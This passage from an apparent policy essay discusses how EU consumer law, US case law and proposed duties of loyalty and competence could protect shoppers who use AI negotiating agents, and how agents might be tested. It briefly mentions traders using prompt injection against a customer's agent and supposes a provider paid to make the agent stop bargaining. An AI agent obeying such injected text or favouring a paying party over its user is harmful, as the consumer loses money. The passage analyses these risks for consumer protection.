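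The Act's rules on personalised pricing would probably not help Leah either. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 bans harmful prices based on profiling only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders don't have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. The proposal describes vulnerability in terms of disability, age, credulity, or a serious misfortune or circumstance that impairs the consumer's judgment, which doesn't obviously cover having a weak agent.

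The general ban on unfair practices might cover some tactics. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a practice is generally unfair if it falls below the standard of care expected of an honest trader and is likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour significantly. Using prompt injection against a customer's agent seems to meet the first condition. The second is less certain, because the tactic changes the software's decision and the customer may never make one herself. The proposal's recitals help somewhat by stating that a consumer who uses an agent keeps her rights. Hard but honest bargaining is unlikely to meet either condition.

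On the day the proposal was published, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) left open whether it would protect consumers well in relation to AI agents and personalised prices, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Enforcement could at least be stronger than under current law. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), the accompanying rules would let the Commission itself investigate breaches of consumer law for the first time and impose fines of up to 6% of a trader's worldwide turnover.

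These rules protect Leah only when she can use her own agent. US law moved in that direction in the summer of 2026, when a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against Perplexity's shopping agent. William Fry reports that the court, on the evidence before it, regarded the user directing the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under the main federal anti-hacking law. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to make its shop easy for agents to use, or to negotiate with them.

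### A duty of loyalty for the consumer's agent

A human agent, such as an estate agent selling a house, generally has a legal duty to put the client's interests first in that task. Lawmakers could impose a similar duty on companies that provide AI delegates. This duty would prevent a provider from accepting a shop's money to make Leah's agent stop haggling at $985. The conflict rule in the Digital Fairness Act is weaker because it allows such payments if the agent discloses them and Leah confirms the purchase.

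Providers might object that commissions pay for free agents. If a strict duty banned commissions, some people would lose their agents or have to buy subscriptions, which could increase the inequality the duty was meant to reduce. One answer is to allow a commission that is the same for every shop and doesn't rise with the price. The provider would still have a reason to encourage Leah to buy something, but not to make her pay more or to favour one shop.

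An agent's loyalty to its user is hard to judge from a single deal, because a bad price could come from a conflict of interest, a weak model or bad luck. But testers could run the same negotiations many times and change only whether the provider earns a commission. If the agent pays $960 on average without a commission and $975 with one, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the conflict of interest costs users about $15 per purchase. The provider would have to give testers access to the system its customers use.

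A more basic objection is that a loyal agent can still be a poor negotiator. Leah's weak agent may do everything it can for her and still pay $985. To address this, the law would also need a duty of competence, and it would have to define how competent an agent should be. Making providers compensate users whenever another agent could have got a better price would be unworkable, since nobody can know what price another agent would have got. Providers might also respond to such a rule by raising fees or making their agents refuse most deals.

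A guarantee against clear breaches would be easier to apply. If Leah set a limit of $1,050 and her agent paid $1,150, the provider would owe her $100. They could settle most disputes by checking the agent's logs. Providers could keep the cost of the guarantee low by enforcing the limit outside the model, so the guarantee would encourage them to install the safeguard that prevents the largest mistakes.

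### Disclosing and testing the quality of agents

Consumers can't easily choose better agents if they don't know how well each one bargains. The CMA asks for transparency about AI systems' strengths and limitations. Its guidance says, for example, that a service using an AI agent to find deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, what data it used and any links with suppliers. For a negotiating agent, it would be equally useful to disclose how much it typically pays compared with other agents and how often it exceeds its spending limit.

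Suppliers have an interest in choosing tests that make their products look good, so an independent organisation should produce the figures. If luck typically moves a price by 10% in either direction, measuring an agent's average price to within half a percentage point takes about 1,540 negotiations. If each side uses 72 cents of tokens per negotiation, that costs about $2,200. Testing ten kinds of purchase separately would cost about $22,000 per agent, which a consumer organisation or a regulator could afford.

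Simulated sales may differ from real ones, however, and shops could behave better when they recognise a test. Regulators could therefore also send agents to real shops unannounced. The DRCF says the CMA has already built and used AI agents to find *drip pricing*, in which a seller adds compulsory charges late in a purchase. Similar agents could ask for discounts and record what shops offer.

Many people won't read the results. A label also tempts suppliers to improve only what it measures, so an agent might learn to get low prices by accepting slow delivery or poor warranties. A label may help confident consumers most, because they are the ones who compare products and switch. Phone makers, banks and employers that choose a default agent for many people could use the results on their behalf, provided they don't earn commissions from the agent's purchases.

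Test results also become outdated when a supplier changes the model behind an agent. Suppliers should have to report such changes and remove the label until the new version passes the same test.
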